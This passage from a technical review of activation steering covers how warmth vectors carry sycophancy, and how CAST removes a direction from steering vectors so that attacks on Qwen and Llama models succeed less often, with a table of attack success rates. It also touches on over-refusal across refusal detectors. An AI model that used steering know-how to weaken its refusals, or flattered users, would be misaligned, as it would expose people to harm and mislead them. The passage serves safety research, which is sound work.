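The full method recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before steering. When the researchers plotted their examples in the new coordinates, almost none fell in the region for warm but not sycophantic answers. If most warm examples also flatter the user, the warmth vector contains some flattery, and rearranging the two vectors cannot make up for the missing examples. Adding examples that are warm without flattery might help, unless the model represents warmth partly as agreement.

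The reason for the recovery is also unclear. A version of the method that adds to the coordinates, instead of setting them, reached a warmth of 42. But adding a fixed amount to one coordinate is identical to adding a multiple of the original vector, so this version's lead over plain addition must come from something else, such as different step sizes.

### The safety cost of a steering vector

Steering can also affect behaviour the engineer never meant to change. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied vectors that seem unrelated to refusal but make models easier to attack. Even a vector for shorter answers raised the average success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B by 8 percentage points.

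Their method, CAST, was published in August 2026. It looks for a direction $r$ of length 1 to remove from a steering vector $v$:

$$v^* = v - (r \cdot v)\,r ,$$

and then restores the vector's original length. It chooses $r$ by solving

$$\min_r \; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{false}} \le \varepsilon_f .$$

The safety loss rises when steering makes typical refusal words less likely on harmful prompts. The effect loss measures how far the model's output moves from what the original vector produced, and the third loss measures added refusals of harmless prompts. Each constraint has a weight that rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once the model meets it. The engineer therefore sets tolerances instead of tuning the weights in a sum of losses.

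Li and Kasneci corrected vectors for corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. They tested unmodified harmful prompts and six types of attack, including three that CAST hadn't been trained on. Each cell gives the average success rate, then the worst case.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
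| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5%, 43.5% | 35.0%, 63.5% | 33.6%, 61.4% | 15.7%, 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0%, 20.6% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 7.5%, 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5%, 4.7% | 12.5%, 51.2% | 10.8%, 51.4% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction from the vector helped much less than CAST did. The corrected vectors kept an average of 105% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than the unsteered model's.

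Both constraints were necessary. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts 13 percentage points above that of the unsteered model. Dropping both constraints raised it 50 points above the unsteered model and reversed the intended effect.

The correction was less effective at higher steering strength. With the corrected corrigibility vector at 1.5 times its normal strength, one attack on Llama still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, compared with 47 points more often with the original vector.

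### A separable cost without a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace specific to safety in either weight updates or activations, which seems to contradict these results. But they compared the dominant directions of whole updates and of large sets of prompts, whereas the claim for CAST is much narrower and concerns one vector at a time.

By choosing $r$, CAST can turn $v$ into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees from it, which leaves many options in a space of thousands of dimensions. The experiments show that at least one of these vectors has nearly the same intended effect and does less harm to safety. CAST stops the steering vector from pushing along $r$, but the model can still use that direction for refusal, mathematics or anything else. A filter on weight updates has a harder task because it must discard any useful learning along the directions it removes.

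The directions that CAST removed also differed between behaviours, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of three such directions from a sycophancy vector, this eliminated only part of the increase in attack success, reducing it from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for that vector instead brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

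Li and Kasneci also tried removing subspaces of two, four and eight dimensions and found no better trade-off than with one. This is weak evidence about how many dimensions the loss of safety occupies, because removing a subspace from a single vector subtracts only the vector's projection onto that subspace. Removing the direction of that projection alone gives the same result, so the differences between subspace sizes must come from the optimisation.

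A developer using several steering vectors could correct each one before combining them, or apply CAST to their sum. Li and Kasneci tested each vector alone, so it is unknown whether the corrections still work when the vectors are combined.

### From three tones to thirty refusal categories

With 30 attributes instead of 3, ORBIT's joint subspace would grow from 6 dimensions to 60. At each token it corrects, ORBIT replaces everything the activation contained in those dimensions with a single direction, which preserves the activation's length but not the information in that subspace. The ability tests used at most 3 attributes, so they don't show how much damage this would do with 30.

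Refusal categories also differ from tones because a model should refuse only some prompts, whereas an engineer who wants concise answers usually wants them for every prompt. ORBIT's gate opens when an activation points away from an attribute, so with a refusal direction as the attribute, it would tend to open widest on harmless requests, which the model should answer. A developer would need a second gate that detects whether a request belongs to a forbidden category, and over-refusal could accumulate across thirty such detectors, as it could across SaP's facets.
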